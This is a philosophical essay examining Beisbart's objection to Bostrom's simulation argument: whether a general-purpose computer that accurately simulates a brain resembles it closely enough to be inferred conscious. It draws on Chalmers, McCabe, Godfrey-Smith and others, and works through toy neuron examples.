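# Beisbart's "Are We Sims?": how computer simulations represent, and what that means for Bostrom's simulation argument

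## What Bostrom's argument needs from a simulated brain

According to the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2003, we may well be "sims", people who exist only as part of a computer simulation. Bostrom counts simulated people as conscious. In *Are We Sims?* (*The Monist*, 2014), the philosopher Claus Beisbart says he thinks the usual reason for counting them as conscious is a bad one. He argues that a computer simulating a human brain, even very accurately, resembles the brain too little for anyone to infer that the computer is conscious.

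### The three alternatives and the formula

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, supposes that some civilizations may last long enough to acquire most of the technology that physical law allows, including vast computing power. He calls this the posthuman stage. A civilization at that stage could run ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of the whole mental history of a people like us, detailed down to neurons or below. If many civilizations ran many of these, simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated ones. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations at our level reach the posthuman stage, almost none of those that reach it want to run ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is a sim.

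Bostrom does not say which of the three alternatives is true. More than twenty years later, in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he still gives only a "substantial probability" to our being sims, and complains that people who find one of the alternatives obvious tend to disagree about which.

The three alternatives come out of a short formula with four quantities in it:

- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it reaches a posthuman stage.
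- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach that stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and have the means.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that such an interested civilization runs.

Bostrom gives the formula with little explanation, and David Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, his notes to a book on virtual worlds, reconstructs the reasoning. The average civilization has H unsimulated people. Each ancestor simulation replays the whole history up to the posthuman stage, so it contains another H people, and the average civilization runs f_P × f_I × N_I such simulations. The fraction of sims among all people with human-type experiences is then

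f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I × H) / (f_P × f_I × N_I × H + H)

and, since H appears in every term, it cancels:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Bostrom's argument depends on N_I being very large. If one civilization in a thousand survives to the posthuman stage, one in a thousand of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilization runs a million, then the product is 1 and f_sim is one half. If each runs a billion instead, f_sim is 99.9 per cent. When N_I is enormous, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is almost zero, and those are the other two alternatives.

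Bostrom uses rough arithmetic to argue that N_I could be enormous. He estimates that simulating one human brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The low figure is extrapolated from a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers had already reproduced, the circuitry that enhances contrast in the retina. The high figure is based on the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) and how often they fire. He then assumes 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds per year, and arrives at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for an entire ancestor simulation. The multiplication actually gives about 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, so his printed range is about fifteen times too low. He compares this range with the capacity of a computer with the mass of a large planet, which on one estimate could perform 10⁴² operations per second. At 10³⁶ operations, that computer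 would need a millionth of a second to run the mental history of humankind, or fifteen millionths with the corrected product. Bostrom says that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much, and on this point he is plainly right.

Bostrom thinks most of the computing power would go to simulating brains. Simulating people's surroundings would take little by comparison, because the simulators need only supply enough detail to keep anyone inside from noticing irregularities. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks.

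*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki 2011) points out a flaw in the formula. H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations have had about as many people as civilizations that do not. In an invented example, one civilization dies out after a trillion people have lived in it, while another reaches the posthuman stage after only a billion and runs a hundred ancestor simulations. The formula gives 98 per cent sims, but a head count gives about 9 per cent. Bostrom and Kulczycki's simpler repair is to assume that the two kinds of civilization do not differ in population by an astronomical factor, and they show that a limit of one million is strict enough. A later paper, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, finds mistakes in the repairs too, corrects them, and judges the corrected arguments much less impressive than they first looked.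 Beisbart leaves questions about the probabilities aside, and his objection would stand even if the arithmetic were flawless.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction to a degree of belief. Under this principle, if a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are sims, and you have no information about whether you are one, your credence that you are a sim should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that x per cent of the population carries without any outward sign, and says that anyone who has not been tested should put their chance of carrying it at x per cent.

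Much of the early debate was about this last step. In *The Simulation Argument*, his annotated list of the literature, Bostrom notes that the philosopher Brian Weatherson was willing to accept every step before it. Beisbart objects much earlier in the argument, before any counting takes place.

### The premise about brains

The formula counts only people who have experiences, so a simulated person without experiences does not belong in the count, however lifelike the simulated behaviour. Bostrom therefore needs a premise that gets him from "this computer is simulating a brain" to "there is an experience here like ours". He uses substrate independence, the thesis in the philosophy of mind that consciousness depends on a system's structure and processes and not on the material it is made of. On this view, neurons can support consciousness, but the silicon chips of a computer "could in principle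 do the trick as well". Bostrom takes the thesis as given, noting that others have argued for it and conceding that it is not wholly uncontroversial.

Bostrom tries to assume as little as possible. He needs only that experience arises whenever a brain's computational processes are "structurally replicated in suitably fine-grained detail", for instance at the level of individual synapses. The thesis need not be a necessary truth, so long as a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious. He also doesn't claim that a program would have a mind merely because it behaved like a human being in every situation. He grants that chemistry below the synaptic level affects experience, but only through its influence on the brain's computational activity. If any difference in experience requires a difference in synaptic discharges, a simulation need not include detail below the synapses.

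This weaker wording makes only a modest claim about consciousness, but it refers to *replicating* the brain's processes, whereas the posthumans' computer *simulates* them. Bostrom moves from replicating to simulating without comment. An astronomer's laptop can simulate the orbit of Mars and predict the planet's position very accurately, although nothing inside the laptop orbits anything else. Perhaps a good simulation always shares some more abstract structure with the thing it simulates, and perhaps in the case of brains that structure is what matters for consciousness. But both claims need an argument, and substrate independence does not provide one.

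Beisbart exposes the gap by splitting the premise in two. The first part is substrate independence, which he formulates as the claim that matter with suitable structural properties will have human-like experiences. The second, which he labels "Sim", is the assumption that if a computer simulation represents the dynamics of a brain successfully and very realistically, then the computer's hardware will have those structural properties. These properties include how the system changes over time, so a likeness between one state of the computer and one state of the brain would not be enough.

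Bostrom needs both substrate independence and the hardware assumption. Beisbart grants the first for the sake of argument and attacks the second. He admits that the hardware assumption looks plausible at first, since one naturally wonders how a computer could track a brain closely without being much like it. To test the assumption, he asks what structure a computer's hardware needs to simulate a brain realistically, and whether that structure is sufficient for consciousness, given substrate independence. He answers the first question by working out a mapping between the computer's states and those of the brain it simulates. He says the second is not really a question for armchair philosophy, but that we can only weigh how plausible the possible answers are for now, because present brain simulations are limited and consciousness in a machine would be hard to detect anyway.

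### What Beisbart leaves out

Before he takes up either question Beisbart narrows the subject, and how far his conclusion reaches depends on how he does so.

Beisbart considers only all-purpose computers, machines whose software, not their wiring, determines what they simulate. Somebody might instead build a special machine whose electronic components are connected as neurons are in the brain. Beisbart allows that such hardware would be very similar to a brain by design, perhaps similar enough for substrate independence to apply, but he sets the case aside for several reasons. Researchers already run brain simulations on all-purpose machines; the Blue Brain Project, his example of an extremely ambitious effort, used a Blue Gene/P supercomputer that also did other work. Special hardware is also harder to build. Finally, an ancestor simulation has to include the simulated people's surroundings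 as well as their brains. The surroundings will certainly run on an all-purpose machine, and since the brains have to interact with them, it seems promising to run the brains there too.

These are reasons of convenience, and they work better as a description of neuroscience in 2014 than as a forecast of what posthumans would do. A civilization with planet-sized computers might not mind the extra engineering, and despite the last reason, it could connect brain-like hardware to an ordinary computer that simulates the surroundings. Still, the restriction fits Bostrom's argument, because his estimates count operations per second on a very large computer and he never says that its parts must be wired like neurons.

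Beisbart takes "very realistic" to mean that the simulation follows many characteristics of the brain at short intervals of time, and that its numerical predictions are true to a very good approximation. How short the intervals must be is disputed. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, points out that a neuron may act as part of one group of cells if it fires at one moment and as part of another if it fires slightly later, so small timing errors could change what the brain is doing. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that brains are noisy and cannot themselves rely on exact timing, so a simulation only has to be as precise as the noise allows. Beisbart doesn't have to take a side. His definition lets the simulation be as accurate as anyone likes, because its conditions all concern how well the results match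 the brain rather than how the machine arrives at them.

The remaining restriction, and the most debatable, is that Beisbart asks only whether a computer is conscious *because it simulates a brain*. He sets aside the view that a powerful computer is conscious simply because it performs difficult computations, whatever they are about. He argues that Bostrom cannot have meant this, because Bostrom would then have had no need to bring in brains. For simplicity, Beisbart assumes that the computer simulates a single brain.

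Beisbart's reason works well against the idea that any sufficiently hard computation is enough for a mind. It works less well against the view in Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which Beisbart cites here. Chalmers holds that a system has a mind because it carries out the right computation, and that the brain matters because it shows us which computation that is. Someone who holds this view has good reason to mention brains, and Bostrom's own statement of substrate independence, which refers to "the right sort of computational structures and processes", reads like a version of it. But Chalmers also holds that a physical system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's steps. For a computation as intricate as the brain's, this means that separate parts of the machine must affect one another in the corresponding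 pattern. Whether a general-purpose computer running a brain simulation meets that condition again depends on its hardware.

Beisbart grants substrate independence, leaves room for brain-like hardware, and says there may be reasons other than close similarity to the brain for thinking a computer conscious. He does not argue that only biological matter can be conscious. That claim is closer to the view of Godfrey-Smith, who doubts substrate independence and bets that experience depends on physical details of living brains that computers do not share, such as slow electrical oscillations across many cells. Like Beisbart, Godfrey-Smith insists that it is not enough for a computer to represent the brain's activity, and that its parts must stand in the right relations to one another. But a defender of Bostrom who proved that silicon can be conscious would answer Godfrey-Smith without answering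 Beisbart's objection.

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, assumes that sims can be conscious and refers in a footnote to Beisbart for a sceptical perspective. But Beisbart disputes a narrower claim, that an all-purpose computer's success in simulating a brain is a good reason to think the computer is conscious.

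## How to compare a computer with the brain it simulates

Scientists often study one thing, the source, to learn about another, the target. For example, an engineer may test a scale model of a car to learn how the car behaves in the wind. Beisbart treats computer simulations as models in this broad sense. The source can be a set of equations, an imagined system, a picture or a physical object, and he argues that a computer simulation contains models of all four types.

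### The four kinds of model

A simulation contains a mathematical model because the computer solves equations that scientists interpret as describing the target. Beisbart's example is F = −kx, which gives a force F, such as that of a stretched spring, from a displacement x and a constant k. But the computer rarely solves the equations that the scientists first wrote down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a program usually breaks continuous change into small steps, so its results only approximate the solutions of the original equations. Beisbart therefore distinguishes the original equations from the computerized model, which consists of the equations the machine evaluates.

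These equations may describe things that do not exist. In physics, for example, an N-body simulation follows N particles that exert forces on one another, and many such simulations use artificial particles unlike any real ones. Beisbart says the equations then refer to an imagined system, which scientists use because it resembles the real one in some respects. He calls this a fictional model, though he does not mean that modelling is a kind of storytelling.

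Many simulations also produce pictures or films, which are pictorial models. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, describes a cosmologist who starts with matter spread almost evenly through space and uses a computer to simulate its evolution until galaxies form. The cosmologist then turns the output, a large set of numbers, into images and animations. Someone watching an animation might say they saw two galaxies merge.

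We learn little about the machine from this. A person with enough time and paper could solve the same equations, the artificial particles exist only in thought, and the film would show the same merging galaxies if a different make of computer had produced the numbers. But if a simulation is conscious, something physical must have the experiences, and the hardware is the obvious candidate. So Beisbart asks whether the computer is also a material model, a physical object that people can use to learn about another object because the two are similar.

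Beisbart argues that a computer must be closely related to the target it simulates, because otherwise people could not use it to learn about that target. The relation is hard to see at first. A scale model of a car has the car's shape, but a computer looks nothing like a galaxy or a brain, and one might say that it is simply an instrument for doing sums. To find the relation, Beisbart deliberately describes the computer in a way that favours the idea that it resembles its target.

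### Pairing the computer's states with the brain's

Suppose that after each step of simulated time, the computer prints a line giving the values of all the variables at that time. Just before it prints a line, the computer is in some physical state that causes the printing. Beisbart pairs this physical state with the state of the computerized model that the line describes. He calls this pairing the simulation mapping and writes it φ. If the computer goes from state c₁ to state c₂ while solving the equations correctly, then φ(c₂) follows φ(c₁) in the computerized model.

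A second mapping, ψ, leads from the computerized model to the target. It pairs each line with a class of target states, because the model leaves out most of what happens in the target. If the model is any good, ψ also preserves the order of states. Beisbart argues that it must, because every prediction depends on it. Scientists describe the target's present state roughly, put the model into the corresponding state, let it run, and translate the result back. Their predictions would be wrong if the target's states followed a different order from the model's.

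Applying φ and then ψ maps each computer state to a class of brain states. If c₂ follows c₁ in the computer, then brain states in the class ψ(φ(c₂)) follow brain states in the class ψ(φ(c₁)). The combined mapping is a homomorphism, which means that it preserves a relation, in this case the relation of coming next.

The following toy example is not Beisbart's. Two model neurons, A and B, have activity levels a and b, in tens of spikes per second. At each step the new levels are

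a' = 0.5a + b

b' = 0.5a

At each step, neuron A's new activity is half its old activity plus all of B's, and B's new activity is half of A's old activity. If A starts at 4 and B at 0, the first step gives a' = 2 + 0 = 2 and b' = 2. The second gives a' = 1 + 2 = 3 and b' = 1, and the third gives a' = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and b' = 1.5. The first two columns below show φ, and the third shows the result of applying ψ in each row.

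| Computer state | Line it prints | Class of neuron states | Class of tank states |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 4, 0 | A fires 40 times a second, B is silent | 4 litres in A, B empty |
| c₂ | 2, 2 | A and B each fire 20 times a second | 2 litres in each |
| c₃ | 3, 1 | A fires 30 times a second, B 10 times | 3 litres in A, 1 in B |
| c₄ | 2.5, 1.5 | A fires 25 times a second, B 15 times | 2.5 litres in A, 1.5 in B |

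The third column lists classes because "A and B each fire 20 times a second" is true of the two cells in many physical conditions, for example at different temperatures or with different amounts of some chemical.

The last column is for a different target, a pair of water tanks. At each step, tank A passes half of its content to B while B passes all of its content to A. Tank A then holds half of what it had plus everything that was in B, and B holds half of what was in A. These are the same two equations, so with only ψ changed, the same run on the same machine describes the tanks as accurately as it describes the neurons. McCabe (2018), in *Universe creation on a computer*, makes the general point that the variables in an equation can refer to many different things, and mentions that the wave equation and the diffusion equation turn up widely.

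A simulation of a whole brain would be a harder case than this example, because it would have billions of variables, and no plumbing is likely to obey its equations by accident. If somebody did build such plumbing, its tanks would affect one another as the neurons do, so it might well share the brain's structure. But the tanks would then resemble the neurons part by part, whereas all we know so far from the two mappings is that the computer's states as a whole come in the right order.

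Beisbart proves even this much only for deterministic simulations, in which each state has exactly one successor, and only for targets that are deterministic at the level of detail modelled. The proof doesn't cover brain simulations that include random noise. He could perhaps extend it by comparing the probabilities of the possible successor states, but he doesn't try. His case against a closer likeness doesn't depend on determinism.

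### Where the likeness stops

Many different hardware states can produce the same line of output. Beisbart does not think this undermines the homomorphism, which only has to hold at some level of detail. He also describes a one-to-one correspondence between computer states and classes of target states, which is right only if we count all the hardware states that print the same line as one state.

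The toy machine shows how such differences arise. If it wrote the new value of a over the old one before calculating b, it would take half of 2 instead of half of 4 in the first step. Suppose it avoids this by alternating between two pairs of memory cells, reading the old values from one pair and writing the new ones into the other. Cells 1 and 2 start with (4, 0). After one step, cells 3 and 4 hold (2, 2). After two steps, cells 1 and 2 hold (3, 1), and cells 3 and 4 still hold (2, 2). If the machine instead starts one step later in the story, with (2, 2) loaded into cells 1 and 2, it still prints (3, 1) next, but the numbers come from cells 3 and 4.

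Beisbart uses this kind of case to argue that φ does not connect the parts of the target with the parts of the computer. Suppose one feature of one part of the target, such as the activity of neuron A, changes very slightly while everything else stays fixed. The matching computer states include all the hardware states that would print nearly the same line, and these may differ from one another in many places. If the inner workings of the two systems corresponded, the matching states would differ only in one natural part of the machine.

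Beisbart takes the observation that values move about in memory from the philosophers Anouk Barberousse, Sara Franceschelli and Cyrille Imbert, who argued in 2009 that the hardware is therefore not a material model of the target. As Beisbart reports their reasoning, it would be one only if the computer always kept the value of a given variable in the same place, so that one could read the state of the model off the memory. Beisbart calls this argument too quick. He says the computer's states need not resemble those of the target, because a match in the order of states is enough for learning about the target, and nobody has to define φ by looking up values in fixed places. But he accepts that values move about in memory, and uses this to show that the likeness he has found is "extremely thin".

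Beisbart may have won this exchange partly because he requires very little of a material model. An engineer measures the scale model of a car, but people who run simulations hardly ever examine the computer. Beisbart stresses this in his later article, where he argues against the view that every simulation includes an experiment on the hardware. A "1.2" on a printout may give the surface temperature of a star, but most scientists could not infer from it what any register was doing. On some networks they don't even know which computer ran their program. This makes the computer an odd sort of material model, but it does not contradict what he wrote in 2014, since a likeness can support an inference without anyone inspecting it.

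Beisbart also describes the mismatch in terms of natural properties, which appear in laws of nature and support predictions. A neuron's firing rate is a plausible example. In the toy machine, the counterpart of "A fires 30 times a second" is "cell 1 holds a 3 and the first pair is current, or cell 3 holds a 3 and the second pair is current". With a real operating system, the list of alternatives would be far longer, and we wouldn't expect it to appear in a law of physics.

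Beisbart's other argument is that the causes would differ even if each variable had a permanent place in the hardware. He shows this with one particle in an N-body simulation. In the model, the particle is where it is because of where all the particles were a moment earlier and the forces that the others exerted on it. The register that holds its position is in its present state because of a few other registers. Perhaps the computer has just added the content of one register to that of another. In a simulation of a thousand particles, a simple program might add up the 999 forces on a particle one after the other, and halfway through, the register holding the sum would contain a number that is not the total force on anything. The causes of a register's state also include the hardware that stores the program, without which the registers would not have changed as they did. Beisbart points out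 that nothing in the target corresponds to this hardware, since a galaxy, for instance, contains no instructions for adding forces.

### McCabe's stronger claim

McCabe denies even the thin likeness that Beisbart accepts. He argues, against Bostrom among others, that a digital simulation has no objective relation to what it simulates. A wind-tunnel model has the shape of the racing car it represents. But if we let the "on" position of a light switch stand for 1 and "off" for 0, that is our choice, and someone else could reverse the two or let them stand for black and white. McCabe says computer memory is like the switch. Its bits represent numbers only under an interpretation, and only the numbers resemble the target, so the resemblance depends on the interpretation. He concludes that Bostrom was wrong to assume that a simulation replicates the brain's structure.

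The two tanks support part of this, since nothing in the machine makes its run a simulation of neurons rather than of water. But McCabe also denies that there is any homomorphism, which does not follow. We choose the mapping, but whether it preserves the order of states is not up to us. Suppose I read every printed "2" as three and every "3" as two. The first three lines then become (4, 0), (3, 3) and (2, 1), and they no longer obey the equations for the neurons. If I instead read every number as double its usual value, the equations still hold, but only the units have changed. So the machine's behaviour limits which readings work. A wind-tunnel model is fairly similar, since it has the shape of every car built to the same design, and the engineers decide which one they are testing it for.

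McCabe allows that an analog computer might be objectively related to its target, because some physical quantity in the computer could change in the same pattern as a quantity in the target. Beisbart also notes that analog simulation is different. Neither exception applies to the all-purpose digital machines Beisbart discusses.

### Could a finer mapping exist?

φ is coarse because it pairs each computer state with what the computer prints next. It treats any two states that print the same line as equivalent and leaves out everything the machine does between lines. Beisbart shows that φ does not match parts with parts, but another mapping might do better.

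In the toy machine, we can pair neuron A with whichever of cells 1 and 3 holds the newer value, and neuron B with whichever of cells 2 and 4 does. If we change cell 4 to 3 after the first step, when cells 3 and 4 hold (2, 2), the next line is (4, 1), since half of 2, plus 3, is 4. Raising neuron B's activity to 30 spikes a second at that moment would have had the same effect on the neurons, according to their equations. The effects also match for any other starting values and any other change of this kind.

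Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, point out that a correspondence is too easy to find in a single recorded run. They require it to hold for other inputs and under interference, and give a small example that meets this requirement. Their target has two variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1, and an input u. At every step x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and u was 1. A machine with one lasting register for each variable can copy this so closely that setting a register by hand has the same later effects as setting the variable. They compare this machine with a circuit that has no loops and uses a fresh component for each variable at each moment, but gives the same outputs for a limited number of steps. Holding y at a fixed value requires fixing one register in the machine but a whole series of components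 in the circuit, so Kanai and Ma conclude that the two have different internal structures.

By this standard the four-cell machine has a slight defect, because holding neuron B steady means fixing both cell 2 and cell 4. A programmer could remove the defect by giving each variable a permanent cell and using a spare one for intermediate results. So whether values move between cells depends on how the program and memory are organized, and general-purpose computers don't have to move them.

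Beisbart's argument about registers is harder to answer. It does not use φ, so critics cannot blame its result on the coarseness of the printouts. But it compares the machine with the target at the level of single instructions. Over a whole simulated step, the new content of A's cell depends on the old contents of A's and B's cells, as it should, and the program stays the same. A defender of Bostrom could say that the program does have a counterpart in the brain, namely whatever fixes how each neuron responds to the others.

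I do not think this reply removes the difference, because the simulated neurons share machinery. Suppose the program stores the number 0.5 once and uses it in both equations. Changing the stored number to 0.4 alters both how much activity neuron A keeps and how strongly it drives neuron B. In a brain, these would presumably depend on separate bits of tissue, so one could be altered without the other. A programmer could store the number twice, but the same processor would still do the arithmetic for both neurons.

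Beisbart has therefore shown that his own mapping is coarse and that the computer and the brain work differently at the level of single instructions, but he has not ruled out a mapping between those two levels. In a note he claims more carefully that the brain and the computer do not match part by part, at least if we divide both into natural components. This claim is hard to assess because he gives no test for whether "the cell that now holds B's value" is a natural component. Kanai and Ma do propose a test, by which a division of a machine into states belongs to the machine, and is not an observer's invention, if the differences between those states affect how the machine behaves and how it responds to interference.

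Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith disagree in the same way. Chalmers says that the parts of a computer really affect one another, and that in a brain simulation they replicate the dynamics of the neurons at some level of abstraction. Godfrey-Smith says that writing values to memory addresses, however quickly, produces only relations that map onto the neural ones, not the relations he requires. They could agree about every cell in the toy machine and still disagree about whether it has the structure of the two neurons.

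A theory that specifies which causal relations count could settle the matter. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal powers of a physical system. It considers pairs of systems made of simple on-off units, where one is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other with full functional equivalence. According to the theory, the two are not equivalent in experience, whatever the simulated system does. This result supports Beisbart only for those who accept the theory.

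## How to judge whether the likeness is enough for consciousness

Beisbart thinks it obvious that a match in the order of whole states is not enough to infer that a computer is conscious. He supports this verdict with a dilemma and does not rely on integrated information theory or any other theory of consciousness.

### The dilemma

1. Not every brain state comes with human-like experience. Some activity in certain regions of the brain is necessary.
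2. Collect the brain states that do come with experience, and then collect all the computer states that the simulation pairs with them. Beisbart calls this second collection C.
3. Nobody can define C by a simple combination of the hardware's natural properties, because very different hardware states can lead to the same output.
4. Suppose the computer has to be in one of the states in C to be conscious. Then an extremely artificial property decides whether the machine has experiences, which is implausible.
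5. Suppose instead that only natural properties of the hardware matter. In those respects a computer simulating a brain does not differ in kind from one simulating a galaxy or a single cell, so if the first is conscious, the others should be too.

If step 5 is right, the computer has experiences because it calculates, whatever the calculation is about. Beisbart says that this goes against the spirit of Bostrom's argument, and he could have put it more strongly. Bostrom counts only people with experiences like ours. If a machine's experiences were the same whether it simulated a brain or a galaxy, we would have no reason to think they were like ours.

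Step 4 draws on an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, yet nobody infers that emeralds dug up after that date will be blue.

Beisbart thinks C is just as bad a basis for inference. We know from our own case that certain brain states come with experience, but it is hard to see how we could infer anything from this about hardware states that have in common only what the machine will print next. Some server processors, for example, encrypt memory with a key that changes when the machine restarts, so the charges in memory that stand for a given firing rate would differ after a restart even though the output stayed the same.

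Still, the variety of the states in C is not enough to disqualify C. Anyone who accepts substrate independence believes that neurons and silicon chips could both support experience, though they have little in common physically. They are supposed to share a structure. So Beisbart needs to show that the states in C lack a common structure too, and his two options may leave something out. We cannot learn from a list of states what the machine would have done if one of its parts had been different, or from the general features of a chip which program it is running. A defender of Bostrom can look at how the parts of the programmed machine affect one another.

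### Two likenesses that do not combine

Beisbart considers the objection that several similarities, taken together, make a computer simulating a brain closely resemble that brain. The brain may be a kind of computer, and Bostrom's premise refers to computational structure. If the brain is a computer, the machine would run computations similar to the brain's as well as trace its states. The building blocks of computers may also resemble neurons.

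Beisbart replies that analogies do not generally "add up". Two systems may match at one level of description and also at another, even if no single, more detailed match at any level covers both.

In the earlier example of two model neurons, the new activity levels are 0.5a + b for A and 0.5a for B, so their sum never changes. A programmer could therefore store the total in one register and the difference, A minus B, in another. At each step, the new difference is (total − old difference) / 2. If A starts at 4 and B at 0, the total is 4 and the difference runs 4, 0, 2, 1. If the program works out A and B just before printing, it prints (4, 0), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (2.5, 1.5), exactly as before.

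This machine's states match the neurons' states in order. Its difference register also behaves a little like a neuron, since it holds a level and updates it by a weighted sum of inputs. But neither register corresponds to neuron A. Each neuron drives the other, while the total never responds to the difference.

So Beisbart is right that the two likenesses need not combine. But he leaves open whether a closer match exists in a given case, calling this a "nontrivial question". The total-and-difference machine has no closer match at the level of its registers, but a program that gives each neuron its own memory cell may well have one.

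### What it takes to implement a computation

Chalmers has worked out what it means for a physical system to implement, or run, a particular computation. He was responding to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If Putnam were right, it would mean nothing to say that a brain has its mind because of the computation it implements. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replies that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation.

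The definition he gives in the lecture *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism* requires a mapping from the physical system's internal states, inputs and outputs to those of the automaton. Suppose a rule of the automaton leads from state S and input I to state S' and output O'. If the physical system is in a state mapped to S and receives an input mapped to I, this must cause it to enter a state mapped to S' and produce an output mapped to O'. The condition covers every rule, including rules that a particular run never uses. A rock that happens to pass through a suitable series of states as it warms up does not meet this condition.

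Even so, the definition is easy to satisfy if the automaton's state is a single label with no parts. Suppose each of the two model neurons has ten levels of activity. The pair then has 100 possible states, numbered 00 to 99, and one of the rules is that 40 leads to 22. A dial with 100 positions could follow all these rules if somebody built it to jump from each position to the right one, but no part of it would correspond to either neuron.

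Chalmers therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, such as (4, 0), and whose rules specify how each component depends on the others. To implement it, a physical system must have a part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require. The dial fails this test because it has only one moving part. To represent a thousand neurons with ten levels each, an automaton with a single overall state would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ labels, whereas the combinatorial one needs a thousand components with ten values each. Beisbart's mapping concerns only whole states, so by itself it supports at most the undemanding sort of implementation.

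Chalmers thinks an ordinary computer could pass the harder test. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he says that a neuron-by-neuron simulation has a memory cell for each neuron, that each memory cell is physically a voltage in the machine, and that the causal pattern among these voltages mirrors the pattern among the neurons. The program makes the memory cells affect one another in this way. If we loaded the two-neuron machine with a program that only halves each number, changing B's memory cell would no longer affect A's.

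On this account, a brain program and a galaxy program give the same chip different causal structures. In a simple simulation of a galaxy, the cells for one particle depend on the positions of all the other particles. In a brain simulation, the cell for a neuron depends mainly on the cells for the neurons that send it signals. An engineer could detect the difference by altering one cell and seeing which others change. A defender of Bostrom can therefore reject step 5 without claiming that every calculation produces a mind.

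In his note about natural components, Beisbart denies that a brain and the computer simulating it share a combinatorial-state automaton, at least if only natural components may count as parts. He does not explain why only these should count, but there are two possible reasons.

Chalmers himself supplies one of them in the lecture, where he discusses an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Newman pointed out that if we may define relations however we like, we can find a given structure in any world that contains the right number of objects. Chalmers responds by requiring real causal connections, and he mentions naturalness as a possible further condition. The total-and-difference machine shows that causation alone is not enough. If we call half the sum of its two registers "part A" and half their difference "part B", these supposed parts obey the neurons' equations from any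 starting point, and still do if somebody changes the registers. We need a rule about what counts as a part to exclude them. Chalmers suggests that each component should have its own region of the system, and Beisbart's demand for natural components would serve the same purpose.

But a memory cell meets both conditions, because it has a definite place and engineers can read and set it. If a program gives every neuron a permanent cell, the demand for natural components does not stop it from implementing the brain's automaton. That demand counts only against machines that move values around or store them in scrambled form.

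The other possible reason is closer to Beisbart's point about grue. When we infer from conscious brains to machines, the inference is safest if it relies on properties that figure in laws. This gives us some reason for caution about neurons that interact only through a shared processor. It does not tell us whether interacting this way matters, since one cell still affects another through the processor.

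The hardware assumption, as Beisbart words it, therefore faces a problem even on Chalmers's account. The total-and-difference machine is perfectly accurate but lacks the structure of the two neurons, so accuracy cannot guarantee structure. Bostrom could adopt a narrower premise, that a simulation has the right structure if it is accurate and the programmer organized it neuron by neuron. Beisbart's only objection to that premise would be the one about the processor.

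### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers also defends substrate independence with the fading qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red). In this thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one by one with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so your behaviour stays the same. If the final silicon brain had no experience, experience must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually. It seems arbitrary that one neuron should make all the difference. If experience faded, at some stage you would insist that you were seeing bright red while you had only a faint impression of pink. You would be completely wrong about your own experience although you were thinking clearly. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that experience would survive.

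In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen shows that we can avoid this conclusion if we make two assumptions. The first is that consciousness has vague boundaries, so in some cases it is indeterminate whether a system is conscious. The second is that conscious brain activity is holistic, rather than made up of separate bits that each contribute a share of the experience. The replacements might then take you from clearly conscious to clearly unconscious through borderline cases, without your reds ever turning into faint pinks. Mogensen does not prove that this would happen, but concludes that we should be less confident of substrate independence.

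Godfrey-Smith objects to the claim that behaviour stays the same. He says real substitutes would alter the timing slightly, so a movement might come a millisecond late or a hand might end up a millimetre off. If behaviour changes a little, experience may change a little too, and later a lot. This weakens the argument less than he suggests, because someone whose hand is a millimetre off still says that the tomato looks bright red, and Chalmers's puzzle was how a clear-headed person could be so wrong about how it looks to them.

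Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't apply to the computers Beisbart discusses. Each chip replaces a neuron and exchanges signals with the same neighbours, so the resulting machine is connected like a brain, and he sets such machines aside. The argument supports the premise he grants, but it neither supports nor undermines the hardware assumption.

A defender could continue the story by having one processor take over the work of two neighbouring chips, keeping separate records for the two neurons, then take over a third, and eventually do the work of them all. Chalmers tells a similar story in *The Conscious Mind*, with a demon in place of the processor and slips of paper for the records. Behaviour still doesn't change, so anyone who thinks experience disappears along the way faces the same awkward choice as before.

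But this second series changes how the parts interact, and the dispute is about whether that matters. Unchanged behaviour cannot settle it. Kanai and Ma describe a table that stores the right output for every possible history of inputs. It would pass any behavioural test, but they deny that it has the internal structure of the system it imitates. If we merged the chips into such a table instead of a processor with separate records, behaviour would stay the same, but many functionalists would not call the result conscious. The defender needs to show that the separate records make the difference, which again depends on Chalmers's account of implementation.

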